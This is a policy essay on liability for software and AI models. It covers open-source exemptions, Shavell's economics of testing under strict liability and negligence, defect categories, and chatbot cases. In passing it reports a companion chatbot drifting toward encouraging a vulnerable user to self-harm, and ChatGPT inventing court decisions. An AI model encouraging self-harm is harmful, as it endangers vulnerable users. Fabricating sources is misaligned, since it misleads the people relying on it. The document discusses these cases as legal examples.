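Another difficulty is that commercial products contain a lot of code whose authors the seller never paid. Choi cites a Synopsys audit of 1,067 codebases. Open-source code appeared in 96% of them and made up 77% of all the code. If a volunteer's library fails inside a closed product, the product's seller should still pay under the argument from inspection and repair, because the seller could have read, tested and replaced the library, while the customer may not know it is there. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission took a similar view in 2020, when it recommended making "final goods assemblers" liable for attacks that exploit known flaws they have left unpatched.

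Choi thinks it is impractical to make sellers of closed-source software bear the whole burden. The average Java application has 148 outside components, which together change about 1,500 times a year, and the volunteer who maintains a component often understands it better than any company that uses it. The law on physical goods does not automatically exempt the maker of a defective part. Choi would therefore make code donors liable as well, but only for professional negligence or gross negligence, by analogy with the law on donated food and blood.

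Even Choi, who rejects the exemption for open source, does not propose strict liability for volunteers. Only nine of the works that Hamin and colleagues reviewed mentioned open source, and none of the nine supported making its developers liable. Hamin and colleagues fear that volunteers would stop contributing, even to fix security flaws, and doubt that a court could sensibly decide which of the hundreds of people who may have worked on one package to hold liable.

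Meyers and Gibert (2024), in *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, think companies that face liability are more likely to restrict their programmers to a list of approved components than to start paying for the upkeep of the libraries they use, though many people expect them to pay. Such a list would still change how companies build software, probably for the better, but projects left off it might get no support.

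One large claim could ruin a small firm, so some might leave the market, though how many is a guess. Clause 1 would let them avoid this risk if their business could survive publishing their code. Hamin and colleagues describe another option, exempting sellers below a certain revenue or number of sales, though a small supplier to a power station might have to remain liable. Schneier expects insurers to cover the risk. One of his readers, Nicholas Weaver, objected that insurers handle unrelated claims well but struggle when a single flaw affects everyone at once. He calculated that the Blaster worm would have cost $16 billion at $1,000 per affected user. Losses of this kind are more of a problem for sellers of very widely used programs than for small firms.

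### Free software and the absence of a sale

Schneier would spare free software for a different reason. The liability he had in mind arises from a contract between a buyer and a seller, and a volunteer who gives a program away has made no sale. If courts did not recognize this, legislatures could pass something like a Good Samaritan law, which protects people who try to help others. Under his proposal, a company that sold a free program such as Linux would have to accept liability, buy insurance and charge more. The Hansen Partnership blog similarly describes the volunteers' position as being that they owe nothing because the code is free, and that a user whose copy breaks has to fix it.

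The absence of a sale is a fairly weak reason for exempting free software from liability. It may defeat a claim for breach of contract, but several of Schneier's readers pointed out that negligence and strict product liability do not require a contract. Choi also cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which a federal appeals court said that an open-source licence can bring economic benefits even when no money changes hands. A company can also easily make a program nominally free. One reader imagined a free version of Windows that needed a $10,000 hardware key. Some companies give programs away and earn money from their users' data, and Chong suggests that those users should be able to claim damages when a breach exposes that data.

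An exemption for open code and an exemption for unpaid supply would protect different people:

| Supplier | Open code (Geer and Kamp) | No sale (Schneier) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who publishes a library with its source | Owes at most a refund | Exempt |
| Company that sells Linux with its source | Owes at most a refund | Liable |
| Hobbyist who gives away a closed program | Liable | Exempt |
| Company that sells a closed program | Liable | Liable |

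If the aim is better testing, it seems that liability should depend on whether software is supplied commercially, not on whether its source is closed. A company that sells Linux has revenue and staff, so exempting it would give up a chance to improve its testing. A hobbyist has no revenue from which to pay damages and would probably stop distributing the program. Access to the source could at most reduce what a business customer recovers. The European Union's 2024 directive likewise exempts free and open-source software only outside a commercial activity.

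### Open-weight and hosted AI models

An AI model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. People often call these models open source, but *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that the comparison with software is misleading. The paper divides AI into eight components, including training data, source code, weights and system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and a developer can open some while keeping others closed.

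Published weights alone would probably not satisfy Clause 1. A customer cannot rebuild the model without the training data, the training code and a lot of computing power, and nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. Suppose a pharmacy runs its chatbot on a downloaded model. It can test the model on thousands of questions about doses before any customer uses it, keep the same version indefinitely, and train it further on its own examples. But it cannot find and delete the line that produces a dangerous dose, because no such line exists. Further training may make the bad answer rarer without ruling it out. The right to disable any part, which is the core of Clause 1, is therefore much less useful to the pharmacy than it would be with an ordinary program.

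Publishing a model's weights also changes who can fix it. Insulet could block the faulty versions of its Omnipod app, but Nobel and colleagues note that a developer cannot patch published copies of a model, enforce safeguards on them or prevent harmful uses. Only the people running the copies can correct them, which is a reason to hold a deployer liable for flaws that it introduced or could have found by testing. But the developer knew when it released the model that it could never recall it, so this seems a poor reason to reduce the developer's liability and a good reason for it to test more before release.

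Scholars have begun to challenge the idea that open models deserve an exemption from liability. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces it to a discredited doctrine that charities need not pay for the harm they do, and Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes special treatment. However, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that several American states have tried to extend developers' liability to other people's misuse or modification of their models, and that such reforms would discourage open releases. This worry is fair when a stranger has deliberately removed a model's safeguards, but it is much less convincing when an unmodified model recommends a dangerous dose.

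In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability here, partly because negligence can cover the decision to release a model openly and product liability may not.

Schneier's reason for sparing volunteers from liability does not fit releases like Meta's Llama models. Meta gave the models away, but it said openness was compatible with profit, and it could afford both to test them and to pay for harm they caused.

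A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet without receiving the weights or the source code. The pharmacy can still test and filter the model's answers, but the developer has the weights and the training data, and can change the model for every customer at once. The claim about inspection applies only partly, because even the developer cannot read weights like source code. It can examine the model much better than its customers can, but not completely. The claims about repair and withholding apply fully.

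Geer and Kamp's reasoning is hard to reconcile with terms like OpenAI's, which make business customers solely responsible for how they use the output. If a pharmacy lets a chatbot discuss doses, their reasoning implies that the pharmacy should bear losses caused by that decision or by its own instructions to the chatbot, and the developer should bear losses caused by flaws in the model.

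## When would strict liability make a company test more?

Economists usually predict how much a company will test by working out what each amount of testing would cost it under each liability rule, and assuming that it picks the cheapest. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) is the standard version of this analysis. It implies that strict liability and negligence lead to the same amount of testing if courts can judge testing well and companies pay for all the harm they are liable for, but both conditions are doubtful for software.

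### The cheapest amount of testing

Let x be the amount a company spends on testing a program, and H(x) the expected harm from the program after that testing. Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage, so a 10% chance of a $20 million loss counts as $2 million. More testing reduces expected harm, but by less and less, because the first tests catch the most obvious bugs. The best amount for society is the x that minimizes x + H(x). Shavell's formula for sellers adds production costs to expected accident losses for each unit sold, but the logic is the same.

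Suppose a company can choose between four testing programmes. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. The last four columns show the company's total cost, which is what it spends on testing plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Testing | Expected harm | Strict liability | Negligence, well-informed court | Negligence, court can verify only the $1m programme | Strict liability, 30% of harm paid for |
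|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.45 |
| Company's choice | | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Under strict liability, the company pays for its testing and for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's. The total is lowest, at $5 million, when the company spends $3 million on testing. Spending another $3 million would prevent only $0.5 million of harm.

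Under negligence, the company pays damages only if it tested less than the court considers reasonable. A well-informed court would set the standard at $3 million of testing. If the company meets that standard, it pays nothing for the remaining $2 million of harm. If it stops at $1 million, it saves $2 million on testing but owes $5 million in damages. It therefore spends $3 million, as it would under strict liability. The only difference is that under strict liability the company, rather than the victims, bears the remaining $2 million of harm.

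A court that set the standard too high would do little harm in this example. If the standard were $6 million, the company would do better to spend $3 million, lose the lawsuits and pay $2 million in damages, for a total of $5 million. Shavell's (2005) survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents*, makes the general point that companies ignore a standard that is far too high and choose the efficient amount of care.

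### When courts cannot judge testing

The $1 million programme might consist of standard automated tests, which leave logs that a court can check. The $3 million programme might add weeks of work by engineers who think through the odd ways a patient could type a dose. If a court can't tell whether this extra work was worth doing, or whether anyone did it properly, it can hold the company only to the $1 million programme. The company runs that programme and stops, because it then owes no damages and more testing would only cost it money. Expected harm is $5 million instead of $2 million.

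Strict liability still leads to $3 million of testing, because the court only has to measure the harm. This is the strongest economic argument for applying it to software. Shavell writes in his survey that, in general, if a court cannot observe some part of a company's care, the company will neglect that part under negligence but choose the right level of it under strict liability. In the 1980 article he applied the same reasoning to research on safety technology. It probably also applies to an AI developer's research into better ways of testing models, because a court could find that the developer failed to run the usual tests but could hardly blame it for not inventing a better one.

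Poorly informed courts can also make companies test too much. A company that cannot predict how a court will judge its testing may exceed the standard to be safe, and Shavell reports that modest errors by courts tend to have this effect. This would not happen in the example, because raising spending on testing from $3 million to $6 million could save at most $2 million in damages. It is more likely when a little extra testing is cheap and the damages are large.

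Shavell's model also assumes a stricter rule than product liability, because the company pays for all the harm it causes, whether or not the product was defective. Having to prove a defect matters less when the program's behaviour is enough to prove it. A court can see that a calculator should not turn ".2" into 2 without studying Insulet's testing. But where courts judge a design by its risks and benefits, their ignorance limits strict liability much as it limits negligence.

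### When companies pay for only part of the harm

In the last column of the table, strict liability leads to only $1 million of testing, no more than negligence with a poorly informed court. The company expects to pay for only 30% of the harm, perhaps because many victims never learn that software was the cause, find a lawsuit too expensive, or have accepted a liability cap. A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court could award. Increasing testing from $1 million to $3 million would prevent $3 million of harm but save the company only $0.9 million in damages, so the company doesn't do the extra testing.

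With these figures, the company will choose the $3 million programme under strict liability only if it expects to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. If it expects to pay for less than one-fifth, it will not test at all unless it has another reason to. The licence in the wholesaler's example left the vendor with 0.5% of the loss, far below both thresholds.

When enforcement is weak, negligence can lead to more testing than strict liability, if the court is well informed. Suppose companies pay for only half the harm they are liable for. Under strict liability, the $1 million programme costs the company $3.5 million in total and the $3 million programme costs $4 million, so it chooses the $1 million programme. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard owes nothing, so the $3 million programme costs only $3 million and the company chooses it.

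This advantage depends on how the court calculates damages. If a careless company had to pay only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, stopping at $1 million would cost it $2.5 million, and it would stop there. Shavell notes that courts often lack the information to separate the extra harm from the rest.

Insurance does not necessarily weaken the incentive to test. An insurer that can see how well a company tests will charge a lower premium for better testing, so the premium replaces the damages as the incentive and the company makes the same choice as it would uninsured. An insurer that can't see this will normally cover only part of each claim, so that the company still has a reason to be careful. If it covered 70%, the company would choose the $1 million programme, as in the last column of the table.

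### How widely to release a product

A company also chooses how much of a risky activity to do, which economists call its activity level. For a driver, this is the number of miles driven, and for a software company, it is roughly the number of copies in use. A company that decides not to release a program chooses an activity level of zero.

Suppose the program in the example would bring in $4 million. Under negligence, the company would spend $3 million on testing, release the program and make a profit of $1 million. Under strict liability, it would also owe $2 million in damages and would lose $1 million, so it would not release the program. If the program is worth only $4 million to its users, not releasing it is the right decision, because testing and harm together would cost $5 million.

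Shavell found that negligence generally leads to too much risky activity, because people who take reasonable care are not liable for the accidents that still happen. He doubted that courts could fix this by judging whether the activity itself was reasonable, which would mean deciding, for example, how many miles somebody ought to drive. He suggested that blasting is subject to strict liability because it is the activity worth discouraging, while the neighbours are only living ordinary lives.

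The argument is less reliable for software that is worth much more to its users than they pay for it. A free program brings in no money, so strict liability could stop a volunteer from releasing it even if its benefits were a hundred times the harm. This is an economic reason to exempt volunteers, as Schneier and others proposed.

In Shavell's model, a company pays for care on every unit, as a carmaker does when it fits better brakes, but a software company can test a program once and every copy benefits. If the program in the example sold seven times as many copies and the harm grew in proportion, $3 million of testing would leave $14 million of harm, and $6 million of testing would leave $10.5 million. Spending $6 million would then be the best choice, because testing and harm would total $16.5 million instead of $17 million. Strict liability would give the company a reason to test more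 as sales grew, but negligence would do so only if courts expected more testing of popular programs.

### What customers know and what they do

A company might test well without any liability if its customers knew how risky its product was. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know the risk at each restaurant will pay more for a safe meal, so restaurants have a reason to be clean. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant cannot charge more for cleaning its kitchen, so in Shavell's model no restaurant takes any care.

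Most software customers are closer to the second case, because they cannot examine the code or easily compare failure rates. In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu (2025) blame the poor quality of commercial software largely on misaligned incentives, most critically that consumers bear most of the harm. Reputation still has some effect, because a company whose product fails in public loses customers. The model's prediction of no care at all is therefore too extreme for well-known companies.

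Customers who underestimate a risk will also refuse to pay for protection against it. Shavell points out in his survey that to somebody who thinks a product will never fail, a warranty seems to raise the price and give nothing in return. This weakens Judge Easterbrook's argument that licence terms are simply part of what the customer buys. Under strict liability the price includes the expected harm, so customers buy the right amount even if they misjudge the risk, except when the harm is something money cannot make good, such as death.

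Under strict liability, users who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. The usual remedy is to deny or reduce damages for careless users, as a jury might do with the patient who ignored the Omnipod confirmation screen. This gives users a reason to take care but no reason to use a risky product less often. Shavell gives the example of a man who uses his power mower carefully but mows more often than he would if he had to pay for his own accidents.

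Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and losses can solve this problem completely when both sides affect the risk. The company and the victim would each have to bear the whole loss to choose the right activity level, but they cannot both do so. One solution is for the company to pay the government while victims bear their own losses. That would give everyone the right incentives, but an injured patient would receive nothing.

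In *Tort Liability for Software Developers*, Beard, Ford and colleagues use this analysis to divide software into two kinds. Intrinsic software is built into a product, such as a car's antilock brakes, and the driver may not know it is there. Extrinsic software is software the user chooses, installs and maintains. They think strict liability may suit intrinsic software, but that it would make users of extrinsic software careless about installing and updating it.

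This objection is strongest against a rule that ignores the user's conduct. It is much weaker if a court can reduce the damages of a customer who failed to install a fix. Beard and colleagues also assume that people who buy software directly can consider expected accident losses when judging its price, which seems optimistic for closed-source programs. Their distinction still helps in deciding how much weight to give the user's conduct. The Omnipod app falls between the two kinds, since patients type in the doses but cannot control how the calculator reads them.

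### When users endanger one another

In Shavell's model, careless victims endanger only themselves. But a software user who doesn't install a security fix, or patch, can also endanger others, because an attacker who takes over one computer can use it to reach the next. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models this problem. Testing and installing a patch takes users time and money, which they weigh against their own risk but not the risk to others, so too few of them patch.

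August and Tunca compared two forms of liability with a government standard for the vendor's investment in security. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from attacks. Under patch liability, it pays some or all of the cost of installing patches. The results depend heavily on zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch for it.

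In the short run, when the program's security is fixed, loss liability does not make society better off. In the long run, when the vendor can invest in security, loss liability can increase both that investment and social welfare, but only if zero-day attacks are unlikely enough. Even then, a government standard can work better. If zero-day attacks are common and patching is not too expensive, the best of the three policies is to make the vendor pay part of the patching costs, for example by giving a discount to customers who keep their software up to date.

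*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a shorter account of the model, is more negative. It advises governments not to impose loss liability where one user's security affects another's. The vendor sometimes invests more under this liability, but it also raises its price to limit the number of users it might have to compensate. People who can no longer afford the program lose its benefits, and welfare mostly falls.

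Shavell counted a higher price as an advantage, because it makes customers take account of the harm. The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about competition. Shavell assumed that sellers compete until the price equals their costs, but a vendor that can set its own price may be selling too few copies even before liability raises that price. Loss liability could therefore make a dominant software company test more and still leave its customers worse off.

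*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay, 2011) models a monopolist that chooses how secure to make its software. In this model, whether liability improves security depends largely on how losses vary between customers. That seems right for software like the order-taking program, where the same bug might cost a corner shop $100 and a wholesaler $2 million. Releasing patches can improve security and welfare however losses are distributed, if the patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop.

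More liability may also change the kind of work a company does. *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016) separates work that prevents attacks from work that limits the damage afterwards. When the provider is liable for all the damage, it spends too little on prevention and too much on damage control. Testing before release is mostly prevention, so a company facing full liability might hire more people to respond to attacks when the money would do more good in testing. Lam proposes combining partial liability with a minimum standard.

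These results are theoretical, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse them. But in all of them, making the vendor pay for every loss is not always the best way to improve security, and the cost of patching matters a great deal. Since 2011, automatic updates have made patching almost effortless for many individuals, which presumably reduces the danger from careless users, but large organisations often still test a patch before installing it.

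### When a developer and a deployer share the risk

Many AI products involve both a developer and a deployer, so lawmakers also have to decide which should pay. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

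In the basic model only the agencies pay for accidents. The developer still has a reason to invest, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model that saves them money. But the developer receives only part of that saving through the fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors.

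Tsoy then adds liability for the developer, which has two opposite effects on safety investment. Let b be the accident costs that safety training can reduce, a the accident costs that remain even with perfect training, and w the cost of running the model. All three are measured per unit sold, on a scale where 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. Safety investment increases with (1 − a − w) × b. New liability increases b, which strengthens the incentive to invest. But it also increases a, which reduces the profit available to pay for safety. Sales also fall, so each safety improvement prevents fewer accidents.

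Suppose a and w add up to 0.5 and b is 0.01, so (1 − a − w) × b is 0.005. If the new liability adds 0.05 to a and 0.005 to b, the product rises to 0.45 × 0.015, or 0.00675, and safety investment rises. If it adds the same 0.05 to a but only 0.0005 to b, the product falls to about 0.0047, and investment falls. Liability therefore encourages safety work when it covers mistakes that a developer knows how to reduce, but can discourage it when nobody knows how to reduce them.

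This is not a strong reason for a state-of-the-art defence, which excuses companies only for risks that nobody could have discovered. A risk can be well known and still impossible to train away, as false statements by chatbots may be. Shavell's argument about activity levels is another reason against the defence. If harm remains after all reasonable training, making the developer pay for it at least discourages releases that do more harm than good.

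Lawmakers might instead move some of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer without increasing the total. In Tsoy's model, this changes neither safety investment nor anyone's profit, because the developer charges higher fees to cover its added liability. An indemnity clause like OpenAI's would have a similar effect.

This result assumes that the two companies can bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety training. That is plausible for a large travel company, but less so for a small pharmacy that accepts standard terms online. The result also assumes that whoever is liable can pay. If a serious accident would bankrupt the deployer, moving the liability to the developer would increase the damages actually paid, and could also increase safety investment. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data steadily reduces accidents, so it applies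 best to frequent, modest errors such as bad advice.

### The "uneasy case" for product liability

Shavell's 1980 model assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run. His survey cites estimates that, on average, lawsuits use up a dollar or more in legal fees, time and court costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. By his reasoning, lawsuits are worthwhile only if the harm they prevent exceeds the combined cost of the extra care and the litigation.

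In the worked example, $2 million of harm remains under strict liability. If victims recover all of it, and every dollar they receive costs another dollar in litigation, the total cost to society rises from $5 million to $7 million. Whether strict liability is worthwhile then depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would not have tested at all, the total would have been $10 million, so strict liability saves $3 million. If fear of losing customers would have led it to run the $1 million programme anyway, the total would have been $6 million, so strict liability makes society $1 million worse off.

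Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky similarly argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that companies already have reasons to make widely sold products safe, because dangerous products lose customers and regulators often set safety rules. Studies of several such products, including small aircraft, had found little sign that liability made them safer. Many victims already receive compensation from their own insurance, and legal costs can raise prices so far that people buy too little of a useful product. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that product liability is often not worth its cost where market pressure and regulation are strong.

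The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was far too weak to justify abolishing liability for widely sold products. They argued that such liability improves safety and compensates people whom insurance does not fully cover. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits. In their view, product liability gives injured people a right to hold the company that wronged them accountable, which neither a regulator nor an insurer can do for them.

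That last argument does not show that companies would test more, though it may be a good reason to keep product liability. The dispute over testing is about how much pressure companies already face, which varies a great deal between kinds of software. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is fairly strong for Insulet, which sells an FDA-regulated medical device to patients who may well hear about a recall. It is much weaker for ordinary business software, which usually needs no regulator's approval and whose customers cannot see how well the company tested it. It is weakest for harm to strangers, such as the owner of a website attacked by a botnet, because they were never customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

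Litigation costs are a problem in general, and they may be especially high in software cases because both sides need experts to explain the code. Shavell could not say in general whether strict liability or negligence costs more to administer. Strict liability brings more claims, but each should cost less to resolve because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. In software cases, much of that saving would disappear if experts still had to argue over whether the program was defective.

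## What counts as a defect in a program or a trained model?

American courts sort product defects into three kinds, and a claimant has to prove something different for each. The American Law Institute defined them in its 1998 restatement of product liability law, a summary that many courts follow. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however much care the maker took. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if a reasonable instruction or warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The rule is strictest for manufacturing defects, so a software company's liability may depend on which kind of defect a bug is.

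### Is a coding slip a manufacturing defect?

Turner and Richardson (1999) pointed out in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* that a programmer's slip has a lot in common with a manufacturing defect. Nobody chose the slip, better design decisions would not have prevented it, and neither the maker nor the user knows about it until something goes wrong.

The difficulty is proving what the intended design was. With physical goods, a court can compare the item that failed with others from the same production line. For example, the bottle that exploded and injured Gladys Escola could be compared with thousands that did not explode. This comparison doesn't work for software, because every copy contains the same bug.

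A court can instead compare the program with its specification, the document that sets out what the program should do. If Insulet's specification for the Omnipod calculator defined ".2" as 0.2 units, the app departed from its design and the patient could claim a manufacturing defect. If the specification required only that users be able to type in a dose, she would probably have to prove a design defect.

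Turner and Richardson concluded that there was no reliable way to tell manufacturing defects from design defects in software. Real specifications are usually incomplete or ambiguous, and programmers make many design decisions while writing code. Courts are therefore likely to treat nearly every bug as a design defect.

A rule that made liability depend on the specification would also encourage companies to write vague specifications. Arthur Reyes, a software engineering student, told Turner and Richardson that he would like to write a specification that his product always satisfied, so that every claim against it would be judged by negligence. Vague specifications would probably make software worse, because testers need a precise specification to recognise a failure. But if all bugs were judged by negligence, the maker of a dangerous machine could escape strict liability for some faults by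 moving safety functions into software, for example by replacing a mechanical lock with code.

### The cost of fixing a bug and the cost of finding it

Most American courts judge designs by the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have cut the risk at acceptable cost. The test suits decisions such as whether to put a guard on a saw, where the guard costs money and may slow the work. Musser (2025) explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that bugs are different because the alternative design is the same program without the bug. Most bugs are cheap to fix once found, but finding them is expensive.

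Whether a bug makes a program defective therefore depends on whether the court counts only the cost of fixing it or also the cost of finding it. Suppose a bug causes $500,000 of expected harm and costs $1,000 to fix, but the company would have found it only by spending another $3 million on testing. If the court counts only the fix, the company could have prevented $500,000 of harm for $1,000, so the program is defective. Almost any harmful bug would make a program defective under that test, so liability would be strict in practice. If the court also counts the search, the company would have had to spend more than $3 million to prevent $500,000 of harm, so the program is not defective. But the court then has to decide how much testing was reasonable, just as it would in a negligence case.

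Musser thinks courts have to consider how the developer searched for flaws. Even Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, who support product liability for software, would have courts compare designs in light of "knowable risks and feasible alternatives". If Musser is right, strict liability loses much of its economic advantage over negligence. Musser would drop the product model and treat software development as a profession, with developers liable for malpractice, mostly to their own customers. That approach describes more accurately what courts would be doing, but they would still have to judge work that often leaves little evidence.

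Claimants would also need expert evidence. In 2012 South Carolina's highest court rejected a claim brought after a child died and a baby monitor's alarm allegedly failed because of its software. The court accepted that a design claim could succeed in such a case, but found the family's expert evidence on the software inadequate. California's alternative test, based on what ordinary users expect, reduces the need for such evidence when the failure is as obvious as Insulet's.

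A company that expected courts to apply the risk-utility test would have good reason to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a product fail. It would also record what it searched for, which alternatives it considered, and why it stopped searching.

### A known flaw left unpatched

When a company already knows about a bug, the court can ignore the cost of finding it and compare the risk only with the cost of the fix. The claimant should usually win. Timberline's memorandum about its bidding program would have been strong evidence in such a case if Mortenson's loss had been a physical injury. But a customer with such a memorandum would often win a negligence claim too, so strict liability adds little when the company knew about the bug.

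Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was when it was sold, so a flaw discovered later may not have been a foreseeable risk at that time. American law deals with later discoveries mainly through a duty to warn existing customers, which requires only reasonable care.

A legislature could set a deadline instead. Under a bill drafted by the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2020, a vendor would have met its duty only by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning about a security flaw. Musser objects that because the bill did not cover ordinary bugs, a vendor close to the deadline would have a strong incentive to rush out a patch, even one likely to do more damage than the flaw. Some patches also reduce performance. Intel fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors with a patch that, according to customers who sued, slowed the processors by up to 50%. The risk-utility test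 works well for a case like Intel's, because the company had a real choice between two designs.

If a criminal exploited the flaw, the company may argue that the criminal caused the harm. Musser lists cases in which courts refused to hold manufacturers liable for other people's deliberate crimes, including one over fertiliser that terrorists made into a bomb and another over poisoned Tylenol capsules. The argument seems weaker for software, because attacks are routine and customers rely on the vendor to keep intruders out.

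### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

The pharmacy chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is harder to judge, because developers train models on examples and feedback, and no specification gives the right answer to every question.

If a developer has said in general terms that its model should not give dangerous medical advice, a claimant could argue that every dangerous answer departs from the intended design and is a manufacturing defect. Chatbots resemble manufactured goods more closely than ordinary software does, because they usually choose their words partly at random. The same question might get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one once, just as a sound batch of bottles might contain a weak one. But every customer uses the same model, and its developer knew that some of its answers would be wrong, so a court would probably treat the problem as a design defect.

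The claimant would then need to propose an alternative design. Further training is a weak option because it might make another bad answer more common. A filter that sends questions about doses to a pharmacist is more practical. Suppose the chatbot answers a million such questions a year and ten of its answers are dangerous. The filter stops nine of them but also blocks 30,000 harmless answers. A court would have to decide whether preventing the nine dangerous answers justifies blocking the harmless ones. It probably does in a pharmacy, where a pharmacist is available, but this is less clear for a general chatbot whose users may have nobody else to ask.

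Courts also consider whether the risk was foreseeable. The problem, according to Yao (2026) in *Acting with AI*, is that the user may not have chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. One answer, which Yao credits to the legal scholar Anat Lior, is to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the general type of risk. A developer can predict that a model will make some false statements, even though it cannot predict which ones. The outcome may depend on how generally the risk is described, because almost every bad answer belongs to a foreseeable type, even though its exact wording is almost never foreseeable. Yao accepts that the general approach can establish a duty of care, but doubts that it can divide the blame between developer and user.

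One of Yao's examples is a companion chatbot that drifts over many conversations towards encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself. The example draws on lawsuits against Character.AI, and a federal court in Florida has allowed one of them to proceed. Testing the model one question at a time would probably miss this fault, so the developer would have to test long conversations.

Yao would use the conversation log as the main evidence of what went wrong. The developer's duty would include building systems that check the user's limits, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps with the user and keep records. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly proposes that courts examine a system's safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. Both proposals would give companies reasons to build safeguards and keep logs, but under both, a developer's liability would depend largely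 on whether it was careful.

It is hard to say whether some failures are even bugs. Musser describes an experiment in which a few pieces of tape made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The tape did not bypass a password or any other security barrier, so it is unclear whether it was an attack or just an input nobody had planned for. A company cannot test every arrangement of tape, but it can test many, and a court might reasonably ask whether it did.

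Warnings are the cheapest response. Many chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong, but this doesn't warn customers that answers about doses are especially dangerous, and American courts generally do not accept a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available. People also ignore warnings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. A company worried about liability would do better to restrict what the product does, such as by making the chatbot decline questions about doses until it has passed tests on them. A licence that forbids such uses, as Insulet's does for life-support systems, doesn't protect anyone if the product still allows them.

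### Dempsey's minimum standard and safe harbour

In *Standards for Software Liability*, the lawyer Jim Dempsey argues that warranty, negligence and product liability all lead to the same question, "How buggy is too buggy?" He proposes answering it with two standards, a minimum for the product and a safe harbour for companies with a good development process.

The minimum would be a list of flaws that no product should contain, taken from a catalogue of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains under a government contract. One example is a default password that users cannot change. If a listed flaw led to harm, the company would be liable however carefully it had worked. The safe harbour would protect companies that followed specified development practices from liability for flaws that are hard to find. Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* summarises the proposal as separating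 flaws that a vendor should have found from flaws it could not reasonably have found, and leaving courts to decide the cases in between.

Under the minimum, a company would search for the listed flaws before each release, since its liability would depend only on whether the software contained them. To qualify for the safe harbour, it would adopt the specified practices and keep records to prove it.

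The most detailed criticism of the minimum comes from Steven Lipner, who created Microsoft's secure development process and now runs an industry body. *Incentives for Improving Software Security* (Lipner, 2024) argues that many serious flaws are easy to describe but hard to eliminate. Memory errors such as buffer overflows make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in major products, and even the best tools miss some of them and raise false alarms. Lipner concludes that a workable list would be short, and that software could satisfy it and still be very insecure. This is a good reason not to expect too much of the minimum, but a weaker reason to leave memory errors off the list, because companies can avoid most of them by using newer programming languages. Lipner says that converting a large product would take years, but liability would give companies a reason to start.

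The safe harbour has to be detailed enough for companies to know whether they qualify, but details go out of date. Dempsey praised a 168-page Microsoft guide from 2011, but Lipner points out that it lists 32 memory errors reported by a 2008 tool for programs in two languages, and requires programmers to fix them, which is of little use to a company with other tools or languages. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, said a safe harbour must evolve to include new ways of finding vulnerabilities. But Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that agencies are often too slow to update rules written for one technology, and that general tort law adapts better.

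A checklist can also replace real testing. A company that has completed every item isn't liable for the harder flaws, so it has no legal reason to look for anything else. It would behave like the company in the earlier example, where the court could verify only the $1 million testing programme. Lipner expects companies to spend money on lawyers, certification consultants and defensive paperwork that they could have spent on security.

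Lipner would prefer software suppliers to declare that they follow a government framework and to publish their development processes, while the government audits some suppliers. This could also turn into a checklist. In June 2025 the Trump administration revoked much of an order that had expanded such requirements for federal contractors, complaining that the order put "compliance checklists over genuine security investments".

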